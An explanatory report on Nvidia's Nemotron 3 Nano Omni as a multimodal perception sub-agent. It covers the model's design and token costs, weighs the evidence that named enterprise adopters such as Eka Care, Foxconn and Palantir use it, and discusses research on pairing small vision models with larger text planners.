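# Enterprise adoption of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as a perception sub-agent

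## What is a perception sub-agent, and what did Nvidia release?

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is an AI model that takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. Nvidia released it on 28 April 2026 and let anyone download it. Nvidia intended Omni to work as a perception sub-agent, which is a model that handles the input for a larger AI system. Omni would read the screens and documents and listen to the recordings, while a second model, usually a bigger one, decided what to do about them. On launch day Nvidia named seven companies as already adopting Omni, including Foxconn and Palantir, and seven more as evaluating it.

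### Agents, planners and sub-agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling models and tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent looks something up, takes an action in some software, checks the result and continues until it finishes the task or gets stuck.

Nvidia gives the example of a customer support agent that has to work from a screen recording, the audio of a call and some data logs. A language model that accepts only text can process the logs, which are already text, but not the recording or the audio.

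A sub-agent is a model that does one kind of work and returns the results to another model. In a customer support case, the planner, which is the model that decides what the agent does next, might send a perception sub-agent a request to identify the error on the screen and what the customer was doing just before it appeared. The sub-agent processes the screen recording and the call, then returns a few lines of text with the error message, the time it appeared and the customer's account of it. The planner compares those lines with the logs and may then look for a known fault, issue a refund or pass the case to a person. If the report left something out, the planner can send a second request.

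On launch day, Nvidia described this role as "eyes and ears", a phrase that IT-Online's *Nvidia launches unified AI model* (2026) repeated. In its technical post, Nvidia used the term "multimodal perception and context sub-agent", where "context" means that Omni should also keep track of what has appeared on screen or in the audio during the task.

Models convert all this material, including images and sound, into tokens. A text token is a word or part of one. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (Deshmukh, Chumachenko, Rintamaki et al., 2026), the model's technical report, gives the rates for images and sound. Omni cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and then merges them four to one, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels comes to 256 tokens and a full HD screenshot, by the same arithmetic, to about 2,000. A second of sound takes only 12.5 tokens, so a ten-minute call comes to 7,500.

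A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Omni's is 262,144 tokens, which Nvidia writes as 256K. That ten-minute call plus fifty full HD screenshots would fill less than half of it.

Token counts matter more for agents than for chatbots. As Nvidia explained when it launched a later model, agents plan, call tools and invoke sub-agents, then feed the outputs and reasoning steps back into the model, so the totals grow quickly. This makes it appealing to have a small, cheap model process the bulky inputs and send only short reports to the expensive one.

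### The usual patchwork

Most companies that want an agent to handle sound and pictures have so far combined specialist models. The Next Web's launch coverage called this a patchwork of vision, speech and document-processing models. In the support case, a speech recogniser would transcribe the call and a vision model would describe frames from the screen recording. A language model would then process both outputs with the logs.

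Nvidia's first complaint about this is delay, because each specialist model has to run in turn and the agent waits for all of them. Running several models also costs more than running one and gives the system more places to fail, according to *Run Highly Efficient Multimodal Agentic AI with NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, a guest post by Nvidia's Nemotron team for the developers of vLLM, a program for running models on servers.

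The more interesting complaint is that context is lost between the models. Suppose the customer mutters "there, it's done it again" as a red banner flashes up. The speech model transcribes the words and the vision model describes the banner, but neither output connects the two because each model received only the sound or only the picture. An omni model, which takes text, images, audio and video together, can avoid this. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that when Omni receives a video with a soundtrack, the picture and sound tokens go into a single sequence in order of time. In this example, the muttered words would end up next to the banner.

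That diagnosis is sensible, but the launch material contains no measurements that test it. Nvidia's headline claim of up to nine times the throughput compares Omni with another open omni model, not with a set of specialists. It is therefore of very little help to a company that already runs a good speech recogniser and a good document reader in judging what it would gain by switching. The complaint about lost context also applies, in a weaker form, to Nvidia's own proposal. Omni processes sound and images together, but the planner still works from a text report and lacks anything the report omits until it requests it.

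### The model itself

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, the model card page that accompanies the download, gives the basic specification. Omni accepts four kinds of input but outputs only text. It therefore cannot produce speech or images, and if an agent uses it to operate a computer, Omni has to express each click as text, such as a pair of screen coordinates.

The "30B A3B" in the name refers to parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Omni has about 30 billion of them (the card gives 31 billion) and uses about 3 billion, called the active parameters, for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its parameters sit in separate blocks, the "experts", and a small router picks a few blocks for each token. The active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes, but all 30 billion still have to fit in memory.

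Omni uses an encoder called C-RADIOv4-H for images and video frames, and one called Parakeet for sound. Both convert their input into tokens for an existing language model, Nemotron 3 Nano, which does the remaining processing.

By default, Omni reasons by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, but a developer can switch this off for any request. The benefit depends on the task. On MMLongBench-Doc, a test of questions about long documents, Deshmukh and colleagues report a score of 57.5 with reasoning and 46.1 without. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen, the score was slightly lower with reasoning (89.3) than without (90.3). If an agent has to wait for Omni at every screen, its developer would do well to switch reasoning off for simple pointing.

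Two more features make Omni suited to working under another model. It supports tool calling, which means it can write a request in a fixed format, such as a lookup of an order number, for the surrounding software to carry out. It can also answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. A program can extract an error code from a JSON field more reliably than from a paragraph of prose.

### Open weights and post-training

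Omni has open weights, so anyone may download, run and retrain the model under its licence. Apart from any savings, this lets a company process its call recordings and contracts on its own machines.

Nvidia's documents differ on how open the rest of the release is. Its technical post promises full access to weights, datasets and training recipes, while the technical report describes releasing part of the training data. The report puts the new image collection at about 6.9 million samples. The supervised part of the training used about 434 million, including repeats and data that was already public. Even so, Nvidia released more than many developers do. The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* contrasted the release with projects that publish only weights.

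The recipes matter because of post-training, which means training a finished model further for a particular kind of work. Omni was itself made this way. Deshmukh and colleagues started with the finished text model and trained it on worked examples in seven stages, adding vision first, then sound, then longer and longer inputs.

Five rounds of preference training and reinforcement learning followed. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and training adjusts it according to a score. For clicks on a screen, the score decreased smoothly with distance from the target. The team also included around 4,000 prompts that had no answer or whose text did not match the image, to train the model to decline to answer. This is useful in a sub-agent because any answer it made up would go straight to the planner.

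A company can retrain Omni on its own material using recipes Nvidia published. In a later post about a larger model, Nvidia (2026) listed data, tools, policies and workflows as things companies might train on. A model trained on a firm's own invoices may read them better than a general model, though someone has to assemble the examples and check the results.

### Omni, Super and Ultra

In its launch post, Nvidia presented Omni as a model to use alongside two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super for "high-frequency execution" and Ultra for "complex planning". In the support example, Ultra would work out how to handle the complaint, Super would make the many small lookups and updates that follow, and Omni would supply the information from the screen and the call. Nvidia's wording allows other combinations, and a proprietary cloud model can replace Ultra as the planner.

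According to Nvidia, Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 model for agentic systems launches* (2026) dates Super's release to 11 March 2026. Nvidia says Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Both counts are more than eighteen times Omni's.

Ultra is also the model that most clearly needs a perception sub-agent. It accepts only text, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, so it cannot open the screen recording. But a company that adopted Omni on launch day could not yet download Ultra, the planner Nvidia recommended. Nvidia's catalogue entry (2026) dates Ultra's release to 4 June, five weeks later. Until then, the realistic choices were Super, a cloud model or an open model from another developer.

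### How the idea developed

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), a November technical report, describes Omni's direct predecessor, a model with 12 billion parameters that handled text, images and video but not sound. It had a 128K context window, and as with Omni, users could turn its reasoning on or off. Nvidia built it mainly for documents and long videos. It was poor at operating computers, scoring 11.1 on OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop tasks, where Omni later scored 47.4. For Omni, Nvidia replaced the underlying language model, added sound and doubled the context window. It also stopped cutting images into fixed square tiles, so a wide screenshot or a tall page keeps its shape.

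The division of labour came from a separate line of work that did not involve perception. The Nemotron 3 family that Nvidia (2025) announced that December consisted of language models in three sizes. Developers were already using proprietary models for the hardest reasoning and cheaper open ones for the rest, and Nvidia recommended routing tasks between the two within a single workflow to reduce costs.

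At its GTC conference on 16 March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a group of "omni-understanding" models, including Nemotron 3 Omni, which would combine audio, vision and language so that agents could extract information from videos and documents. Nvidia did not present the model as subordinate to another model until the April release, when it added "Nano" to the name and described the model as a "sub-agent".

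Nvidia followed the text-only Nano with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August, and announced on 1 December that Nemotron 4 would begin with a new Super model in early 2027. The release most relevant to Omni is Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which came out on 15 October. It has 120 billion parameters and does the reading and the reasoning in one model. Nvidia's *Open From Data Center to Desktop* presents this as an advantage because agents no longer have to route tasks between separate systems. Nvidia used much the same argument in April against keeping speech and vision in separate models. The same reasoning now applies to separating perception from planning, at least for documents and images. Super VL cannot yet handle the whole support example. Nvidia says it understands text, images, documents and video, but does not list audio, so the recording of the call would still need another model.

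## Which companies were named as adopters, and what is known of their use?

On launch day, Nvidia said that Aible, Applied Scientific Intelligence, Eka Care, Foxconn, H Company, Palantir and Pyler were "already adopting" Omni, and that Dell Technologies, Docusign, Infosys, K-Dense, Lila, Oracle and Zefr were evaluating it. Nvidia did not explain what it counted as adoption, so the adopters could include both companies running Omni for paying customers and companies that had only tried an early copy and hoped to do more.

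### The launch lists in the press

Most of the trade press repeated Nvidia's lists, sometimes in firmer language. Verdict wrote that the seven adopters had "already begun integrating" Omni into their products, but gave no evidence beyond Nvidia's announcement. The Next Web's *Nvidia is no longer just selling the shovels* shortened both lists, then listed uses, starting with visual inspection on factory floors. The article gives no example of Foxconn or any other company using Omni for inspection, though naming Foxconn shortly beforehand could suggest a connection.

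MPost's *NVIDIA Launches Nemotron 3 Nano Omni To Advance Unified Multimodal AI* differs from Nvidia's announcement on eight companies. Both list Aible, Applied Scientific Intelligence, Eka Care, H Company and Pyler as adopters, and Dell, Docusign, Infosys, Oracle and Zefr as evaluators.

| Company | Nvidia | MPost |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | adopting | not listed |
| Palantir | adopting | evaluating |
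| K-Dense | evaluating | not listed |
| Lila | evaluating | not listed |
| Amdocs | not listed | evaluating |
| IQVIA | not listed | evaluating |
| Quantiphi | not listed | evaluating |
| Tata Consultancy Services | not listed | evaluating |

MPost gave no source for its names, and no other outlet is known to have published the same version. Why it differs from Nvidia's is unknown. Nvidia's post is the better authority on what Nvidia claimed, but the disagreement concerns the two most famous adopters, Foxconn and Palantir, so what those companies have published also matters.

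Of the four extra companies named, Amdocs, which sells software to telecoms companies, has published a test of Nemotron models, but the test did not include Omni. *The Agentic Shift* compares Nemotron 3 Super and the text-only Nemotron 3 Nano with OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models on real telecoms prompts, with strict checks on the format of the answers.

### Four grades of evidence

Public evidence that a company uses Omni falls into four grades. The weakest is a place on Nvidia's list with nothing from the company to support it. A statement from the company about what it did with the model is stronger, and a product that customers can try is stronger still. The strongest is a measured result from testing Omni on the company's own kind of work, reported with enough detail to interpret it.

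A company need not go through these stages in order. It could publish a careful test of Omni without ever selling a product based on the model, or do the reverse. H Company confirmed its use of Omni in Nvidia's launch post, where its chief executive praised the model's speed at reading screens.

This section counts only evidence that names Omni, because Nvidia uses "Nemotron" for a whole family of models, most of which cannot process images or audio. The names are easy to confuse. For example, "Nemotron 3 Nano 30B" in a software catalogue is the text model inside Omni and cannot process a screenshot. Much of what Nvidia's partners have announced since April concerns "Nemotron open models" in general, so it is unclear whether Omni was involved.

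### Aible

Aible sells AI agents that businesses can run under their own control, including on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. One of its products, AibleClaw, is an agent for long-running tasks.

Aible provides limited confirmation of its adoption on a web page headed "AibleClaw Now Powered by NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni". In a subheading, it advertises a multimodal model "without surprise bills", which suggests that cost was part of the appeal. In October 2026, the text underneath was about the later Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and did not mention Omni. The page's title ends in "Copy", so Aible may have reused its Omni announcement for the later model and left the old heading in place.

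All the figures on the page are for Lightning. Aible found that Lightning, running on one Nvidia H100 processor, was over 57% faster than Qwen 3.5 35B A3B, an open model of similar size, running on two. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, Lightning scored 96.7% and Qwen 86.7%. Neither test used images or recordings, so the results don't help in judging Omni as a perception sub-agent.

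Aible's account of post-training is more useful because it concerns the same kind of model as Omni. Aible had wanted to use the output of the larger Nemotron 3 Super to train the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano as a faster, cheaper specialist. It held off because mixture-of-experts models were then harder to post-train than dense ones, in which the model uses every parameter for every token. An attempt with a mixture-of-experts model of similar size cost $16.90, used 800 rows of a customer's data and brought only inconsequential gains. With Lightning and a newer Nvidia recipe, Aible spent $0.80 on 400 rows of the same data and improved accuracy by 20% over the base model. The task was to turn plain-language questions into database queries.

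Aible's experience suggests that retraining Omni in April may have been harder than Nvidia promised at launch, and that the tools have improved since then. But Aible has not reported trying those tools on Omni, and training a model to read invoices or recordings would need different examples from training it to write queries.

Aible has not described what Omni does inside AibleClaw. The product's most popular air-gapped version runs Nemotron 3 Super on a small desktop computer, either Nvidia's DGX Spark or Dell's equivalent. Super reads only text, so Omni could complement it by reading the customer's documents while Super does the planning. Aible does not say whether it pairs them this way, or which inputs Omni would receive. AibleClaw is a real product, but prospective customers have to request a briefing. Nothing public shows whether the current version contains Omni, so the only evidence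 of Aible's adoption is the company's own confirmation.

### Applied Scientific Intelligence

Applied Scientific Intelligence (ASI) is the least documented adopter. Nvidia named it in the launch post but did not describe what the company does, which inputs it gives Omni or which planner it uses. No statement from ASI about Omni has been found.

Only Nvidia has named Applied Scientific Intelligence as an adopter, so the company belongs in the lowest grade. Its name suggests work with scientific research, which would fit the model. Nvidia recommends Omni for scientific discovery, among other fields, and reading papers full of charts and tables is an obvious use for it. But any such use by the company is an inference from its name and Nvidia's marketing.

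### Eka Care

Eka Care (styled EkaCare) makes health-record software in India. Doctors use it to keep patient files and turn consultations into clinical notes, and patients use it to store prescriptions and test results. The company's post about Omni is by far the most detailed account from any of the five companies considered here.

Eka Care published the post on 27 April, the day before Nvidia released the model, after testing an early copy (EkaCare, 2026). The company has difficulty because very little medical information in India arrives in a tidy form. One visit to a doctor can produce a handwritten prescription, a stack of photocopied lab reports and a fast conversation that switches between Hindi and English. Until now, each of these has needed its own software. Eka Care gives the example of a patient who says "sugar is up this month". The remark is safe to act on only when the system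 also has the patient's HbA1c result, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over several months, and the prescription showing the diabetes drug metformin. Nvidia makes the same complaint about lost context.

Eka Care tried Omni on two common tasks. In the first, Omni received either a consultation transcript or a photograph of a prescription or clinical note, and had to produce a record in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, with a separate entry for each item. In the second, it had to turn lab reports, many of them several pages long and poorly scanned or photographed on a phone, into structured reports with reference ranges and the standard LOINC code for each test. Eka Care did not train Omni further or give it worked examples.

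According to Eka Care, Omni achieved higher "structural-parsing accuracy" in both jobs than the open base models the company had used to build Parrotlet, its own series of medical models. The result is encouraging but hard to assess, because Eka Care did not give scores, say how many documents it tested or name the models it compared. It also did not define structural-parsing accuracy. If the term means that each piece of information landed in the right field, a record could score well with the wrong dose in the dose field, even though a clinic needs the dose itself to be right.

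Omni beat the untuned, presumably older models that Eka Care built Parrotlet from. There is no reported comparison with the finished Parrotlet models, which have gone through what the company calls deep, deliberate fine-tuning for Indian medicine. Eka Care claims only that Omni "could match or exceed" Parrotlet after similar training, and that one model might then do the work of several.

The company's developer pages describe the work Omni would have to take over. One model in the series, Parrotlet-A-EN-5B, transcribes English medical speech. Eka Care built it by joining the audio-processing half of Whisper V3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to MedGemma, Google's medical language model. Another, Parrotlet-E, converts medical terms in English and twelve Indian languages into lists of numbers, so that software can match a term in Tamil with its standard English code. Omni outputs only text, so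 it would not obviously take over that second job. Eka Care would probably still need more than one model after a successful move to Omni.

Eka Care appears to have tested Omni only on text and images, and never on audio, the input that distinguishes an omni model from an ordinary vision model. The company describes the consultation input as a transcription, which suggests that another system had already converted the speech to text. Eka Care planned to fine-tune Omni later to follow consultations in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, while Nvidia supports only English.

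The most ambitious claim in EkaCare's post is that a model trained on several kinds of input reasons better in all of them, so that practice with lab tables improves its handling of a doctor's spoken diagnosis. EkaCare takes Omni's improvement over the earlier base models as strong support for this idea, but the comparison cannot show it. Omni differs from those models in its design and training data as well as its range of inputs, and any of these could explain the improvement. A fair test would compare two versions of one model, only one of them trained on sound.

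Eka Care also wants to use Omni in a different role from the one Nvidia proposed. Omni would be the "reasoning core" of agents that take a patient's details before a visit, arrange follow-up and run safety checks. The model that reads a lab report would also decide what to do about it, which is a planner's job, and the post does not name any larger model that would supervise it. Acting on a report is a very different test of a model with 3 billion active parameters than parsing one, and Eka Care has reported results only for parsing.

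Eka Care described its work with Omni as an "early-access evaluation", and Nvidia called the company an adopter the next day. Eka Care promised to update its post as testing continued, but the post still describes Omni as unreleased. On 5 May it published another technical article, about its medical tools and how well frontier models use them. Eka Care has confirmed that it tested Omni and reported a favourable comparison, but without giving figures. It has not announced a product that runs on the model.

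### Foxconn

Foxconn, the world's largest electronics manufacturer, has worked with Nvidia on factory software for some time, but no published descriptions of those projects mention Omni. For the projects that involve video, Nvidia credits other technology.

The largest project is Foxconn's MoMClaw, a system of agents for running a factory, which Nvidia announced at its GTC Taipei event in June 2026. It connects sensors, machine signals and other systems with hundreds of specialised agents. A plant manager can ask it questions in ordinary language, such as why a machine is producing faulty parts, and get back an answer with a plan of action. Foxconn is building it on FOX, an Nvidia blueprint (a reference design that companies adapt) for a "factory manager" agent that directs other agents.

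The arrangement looks a lot like the division of labour that Nvidia proposed for Omni. FOX also uses Nemotron models, but Nvidia does not say which ones, and much of what a factory manager agent handles is machine readings and alerts, which a text model can process. Foxconn expects MoMClaw to cut the time needed to find a fault's root cause by 80%, raise labour productivity by 15% and reduce machine failures by 10%. These projections are for the whole system, so one could infer little about Omni from them even if the system included it.

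The same announcement describes a smaller project that is closer to perception work. DeepHow, a software company, is developing an agent for Foxconn that watches workers assemble circuit boards for Nvidia's GB300 servers and helps them follow the correct procedure. Nvidia promotes Omni for this kind of video understanding, but the model it names here is Cosmos 3, which belongs to a separate family and works with Nvidia's blueprint for video search and summarisation. Nvidia says the agent helps raise first-pass yield, the share of boards built correctly the first time, by 3%.

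Foxconn has used the same video blueprint for an agent that monitors the factory floor. Nvidia's *Foxconn Develops Physical AI Enabled Smart Factories With Digital Twins* gives the example of detecting people who enter restricted areas. It does not mention Omni either.

Foxconn may well be using Omni somewhere else. The model would suit reading work instructions and supplier documents, and a manufacturer has little reason to publicise such use. But the only public evidence is Nvidia's statement, so Foxconn gets the same evidence grade as Applied Scientific Intelligence, even though far more has been published about Foxconn's work with Nvidia.

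### Palantir

Palantir makes software that government agencies and large companies use to combine their data and act on it. Its AI Platform, AIP, lets customers connect AI models to that data, so including a model in AIP is the most direct way to offer it to Palantir's customers.

Nvidia named Palantir as an adopter of Omni in April 2026. Palantir was offering Nvidia models to its customers before Omni existed. In an earlier collaboration, it added two to its model catalogue: Nemotron Super, a reasoning model with 49 billion parameters, and NeMo Retriever, which helps software search a customer's documents. Customers could use both from the day that collaboration was announced, but only if Palantir hosted their systems in the United States.

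In June 2026, Palantir introduced an engine for running and training Nemotron models inside closed government networks. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how it works. An agency installs a Nemotron model on its own computers, which may be air-gapped, and trains it on its own data. Palantir's software controls which data the model can use and keeps records for auditors. Staff feedback and new data from using the model go into further training, all inside the agency's network. The agency owns the resulting weights, which matters because they can retain some of what is in its records, and it may not want a supplier to hold a copy.

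An arrangement like this requires open weights, and Constellation Research's *Palantir, Nvidia bring Nemotron open models to sovereign AI* gives two further, commercial reasons for choosing Nemotron. Organisations are struggling with the cost of AI tokens and want to reduce it by using open models. Many also refuse to use Chinese open models, or are not allowed to, which removes much of Nemotron's competition.

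All of this applies to Omni as much as to any other Nemotron model, but Nvidia's post on the engine refers throughout to "Nemotron open models" and never names Omni. Constellation Research does not name it either. Both emphasise customising models with an agency's operational knowledge, and neither describes agents that read screens or listen to recordings. An agency with many scanned files and recorded interviews would still have good reason to want a perception model that works offline.

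Palantir's own documentation points against Omni, at least for AIP. On 19 November 2026, nearly seven months after the launch, Palantir's *Supported LLMs* included four Nvidia models:

- Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, the text model
- Nemotron 3 Super 120B
- Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, a version of the older reasoning model
- Llama 3.2 NV EmbedQA 1B, a model for searching documents

Omni was not among them. Slow updating probably doesn't explain its absence, because the same list had experimental entries for GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4, which were far newer.

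Palantir offers separate models for the jobs that Omni would do. It hosts one called Document Information Extraction and has several that transcribe speech. It tells customers whose systems cannot connect to OpenAI's services, directly or through Microsoft's Azure cloud, to use Whisper Large V3, which Palantir hosts itself. This presumably applies to closed government networks, so Palantir's standard offering there looks like the mix of specialist models that Nvidia wanted Omni to replace.

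The engine could still include Omni, because the list covers the models that Palantir supports on AIP and the engine might include others that the company has not published. Palantir also lets customers connect their own models, so an agency that wanted Omni could probably run it and call it from Palantir's software. But that would be the customer's choice and would not make Palantir an adopter in any strong sense.

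The Palantir engine is good evidence that Palantir is committed to Nemotron, but public evidence does not establish that Omni is part of it. The only support for Omni in particular is Nvidia's launch-day sentence, and MPost listed Palantir as only evaluating the model. Palantir belongs in the lowest grade until the company itself names Omni.

### What became of the evaluators

There is more evidence of work with Omni at some of the companies that Nvidia listed as evaluating it than at the adopters. Dell is the clearest case. Its online catalogue of AI models has an entry for Omni, which reproduces the text of Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B-A3B-Reasoning-FP8* and adds a list of compatible Dell machines. They range from large servers to the Dell Pro Max with GB10, the desktop computer on which Aible runs Nemotron 3 Super. A Dell customer can therefore pick a machine, download the model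 and start work. This counts as a product that can be used under the four grades. The entry is evidence that Dell sells hardware for Omni, but not that Dell uses the model in its own business.

Oracle also announced, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, that customers could import Omni into a dedicated cluster, a group of machines reserved for one customer, in its OCI Enterprise AI service. Oracle presented this as a way to build applications on a model that customers can inspect and adapt. But in June 2026, Oracle's technical documentation page *Supported NVIDIA Nemotron Model* did not include Omni among the Nemotron models that customers could import into its Generative AI service. It listed four, all text-to-text models. The documentation may have lagged behind the announcement, or the two pages may cover different services.

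Both companies rent or sell the computers on which models run, so they have a reason to offer Omni whether or not they found it useful. The evaluations at Docusign and Infosys would be more informative, but there is no known public account of how they went, or of how K-Dense's went. Docusign handles contracts, one of the document types for which Nvidia recommends Omni. Zefr is interested in video.

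Lila Sciences, which applies AI to scientific discovery, is the evaluator whose later choices are most relevant to Omni. In June 2026 Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* described Lila as using Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, both text models, along with Nvidia's training software. By October Lila was customising Nemotron 3.5 Super VL for scientific discovery and search, according to Nvidia.

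A company that works mainly with scientific papers has much less need for a separate perception sub-agent once it has Super VL. But Lila has not said it rejected Omni, and it could be using both.

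## How does the model share work with a cloud model or a larger open model?

In its launch post, Nvidia stated that Omni "can work alongside proprietary cloud models or other NVIDIA Nemotron open models".

Omni can run with almost any planner, because it returns text and every planner accepts text. Nvidia's launch posts give no results for Omni with any particular planner, so they don't show how well any pair performs. The nearest evidence comes from studies that paired other small vision models with larger text models.

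### One request, step by step

Nvidia does document how to set up one pair. Nvidia's *Set Up Task-Specific Sub-Agents* is a guide for NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running an AI assistant called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a restricted area of a computer. In the guide's example, Nemotron 3 Super is the planner and Omni runs a sub-agent called "vision-operator". A request about a screenshot would go like this:

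1. Super receives the task. It accepts only text, but a file of standing instructions tells it to delegate image tasks.
2. Super calls a tool named "sessions_spawn", which starts the sub-agent. It passes on a question and the location of the screenshot in a shared folder, so the image itself never goes through Super.
3. The sub-agent opens the file and sends Omni the image with the question.
4. Omni returns its answer as text or, if the request asks for it, as JSON.
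5. Super checks the answer, then asks another question, acts or hands the case to a person.

The check in the last step may miss a plausible misreading, because neither ordinary code nor Super can compare the answer with the screenshot. Code can confirm that the JSON is complete and that a date is valid, and Super can compare the answer with other information, such as a log.

According to Nvidia's model card, the interface accepts images but not PDF files, so a script has to convert each page to an image first. The card's example settings allow up to 16,384 tokens for Omni's reasoning, which appears in the reply. Unless a developer turns the reasoning off or strips it out, the planner could receive many pages of it.

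### What the planner receives

Omni could describe the whole file before the planner sends any queries. The planner could then use the description for many questions without calling Omni again. But Omni has to choose which details to include before those questions are available. A description of a screen recording might mention a red error banner but leave out the reference number underneath it, and the planner would have no indication that the number exists. Full descriptions are also long, and the planner has to process all of the text whether or not it needs it.

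Asking Omni a specific question, such as "What is the reference number under the banner?", produces a much shorter handover, containing the number and very little else. However, the planner misses anything it did not ask about, such as a second account open in another tab, and each new question requires another call.

The third option is a set of structured fields, such as the error message, the time it appeared and its coordinates on the screen. For a document, the fields would include the page number. A person checking the output can then go straight to the right page or second. The output omits anything the developer didn't define a field for, such as a customer's hesitation or a contradiction between a handwritten note and the printed total. A required field can also lead Omni to guess, so the format should allow "not visible" as a value.

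These forms can be combined. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) prompted the vision model for a detailed description, with particular attention to what the question required. The reasoning model then received the description and the question.

*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) compared several kinds of output that a vision model can pass to a text model for reasoning. The vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produced a general description, a description aimed at the question, a tentative answer or a combination of these. The best combination was a general description with a tentative answer, which improved on the vision model alone by 7% when the text model was Qwen3-8B. So it may be worth having a perception sub-agent return a tentative answer along with its description, although a wrong answer could mislead the planner.

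*Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) takes structure much further. Vision modules detect what is in a scene, and a fixed program, without a language model, compiles their output into a compact text record for a text-only model. The paper also warns that earlier comparisons between giving a model an image and giving it a text description were unreliable, because the text usually covered a privileged selection of the scene and its fixed vocabulary could contain the wording of the answer. A company testing Omni could make the same mistake if its form has a field called "duplicate charge", since the field name gives the planner part of the diagnosis before Omni has processed any input.

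For customer support, a few fixed fields plus one free-text field for anything unusual seems a sensible start, with follow-up questions for the rest.

### The support case, with token counts

Suppose a customer complains of paying twice. The company has a ten-minute recording of the call, a silent two-minute screen recording and some logs. It uses a cloud model as its planner, and Omni supplies that model with text.

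The audio takes 7,500 tokens. For video, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* reports that 512 frames of 512 by 512 pixels produce about 75,000 tokens after the model merges the frames in pairs. At that rate, two minutes of video at one frame per second takes about 17,600 tokens. The rest of the estimate assumes 4,000 tokens for the planner's instructions, the complaint and the logs, and short messages in both directions, with Omni's reasoning turned off.

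The planner's first message requests JSON giving the error shown in the recording, when it appears, what the customer did just before, and what the customer says about it on the call. Omni returns the error "Payment session expired" at 1:14, after the customer pressed the payment button twice, and notes that the customer mentions two charges at 6:32 in the call. It marks the reference number under the error message as unreadable because the software had shrunk the frames.

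The logs show several failed payments around that time, so the planner needs the reference number. In its second message, it requests the number shown at 1:14, and the software extracts that frame in full HD, which adds about 2,000 tokens. Omni returns the number. The planner matches it to a duplicate charge in the logs and orders a refund.

| Step | Model | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|
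| Ask about the two recordings | Planner | 4,000 | 80 |
| Process the recordings and answer | Omni | 25,180 | 120 |
| Check the logs and ask for the reference | Planner | 4,200 | 40 |
| Read the reference in the full HD frame | Omni | 2,040 | 20 |
| Match the charge and order the refund | Planner | 4,260 | 150 |

The planner's input grows slightly with each call because the software resends the earlier messages. Over its three calls, the planner receives 12,460 tokens, while Omni receives 27,220. With reasoning on, Omni could generate more tokens before one answer than the planner receives in the entire case.

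Shrinking the frames kept the first request small. In full HD, at the still-image token rate, the video alone would have used about 120,000 tokens, nearly half of Omni's context window. Starting with small frames and then requesting one sharp image uses far fewer tokens, as long as the first pass finds the right moment.

### Does one model mean fewer calls?

Nvidia complains that separate specialist models add "inference hops", meaning extra model calls. As a rough check, in the support case, separate speech and vision models would take two perception calls in the first round, while Omni would take one. The second round needs only vision, so it would take one perception call either way. The planner would still make three calls, so Omni reduces the total from six to five.

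Replacing separate speech and vision models with Omni brings a small saving, but it may not shorten the wait at all, since the two models can run at the same time. The argument for combining them is stronger when an agent repeatedly needs sound and pictures together, or when the existing vision model accepts only one frame per call. It doesn't apply to an agent that only handles screenshots, because Omni would replace only one model.

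A planner that accepted recordings directly might finish the whole case in one call. Compared with that, splitting the work between Omni and a planner adds as many as four calls. Nvidia describes Omni as working within a "single shared perception-to-action loop", but that description fits H Company's design better, because the same model processes the screen and chooses the clicks. With a separate planner, the loop includes a text handover between the two models, however good Omni is.

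The better argument for the split is that the planner takes in fewer tokens. If it had accepted the recordings directly, at Omni's token rates, it would have taken in about 29,100 tokens in its one call, more than twice the 12,460. The difference would grow if the case continued. Ten further steps would each resend the 25,100 tokens of sound and video, adding about 251,000 tokens, although a provider may charge less for repeated input. Nvidia says the token histories of multi-agent systems are 15 times as long as those of standard chat.

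### Research on separating perception from reasoning

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement very close to the one Nvidia proposes. A small vision model received the image and the question, and a large model, working only from text, sent it questions about both. The two could exchange messages for up to five turns before the small model gave the final answer. The large model was either DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text, or GPT-4o with its vision unused.

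The tests were MMMU, which has college-level questions with images; MMMU Pro, a harder version of it; and MathVista and MathVision, two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| System | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
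| GPT-4o with text from Qwen | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with text from Qwen | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the last row, where a text model with a small helper beats GPT-4o on three of the four tests. But much of that success comes from the text model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 42.6 on MathVision with no image and no helper, higher than GPT-4o with the image. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no version of DeepSeek-R1 with its own vision was available for a fair comparison.

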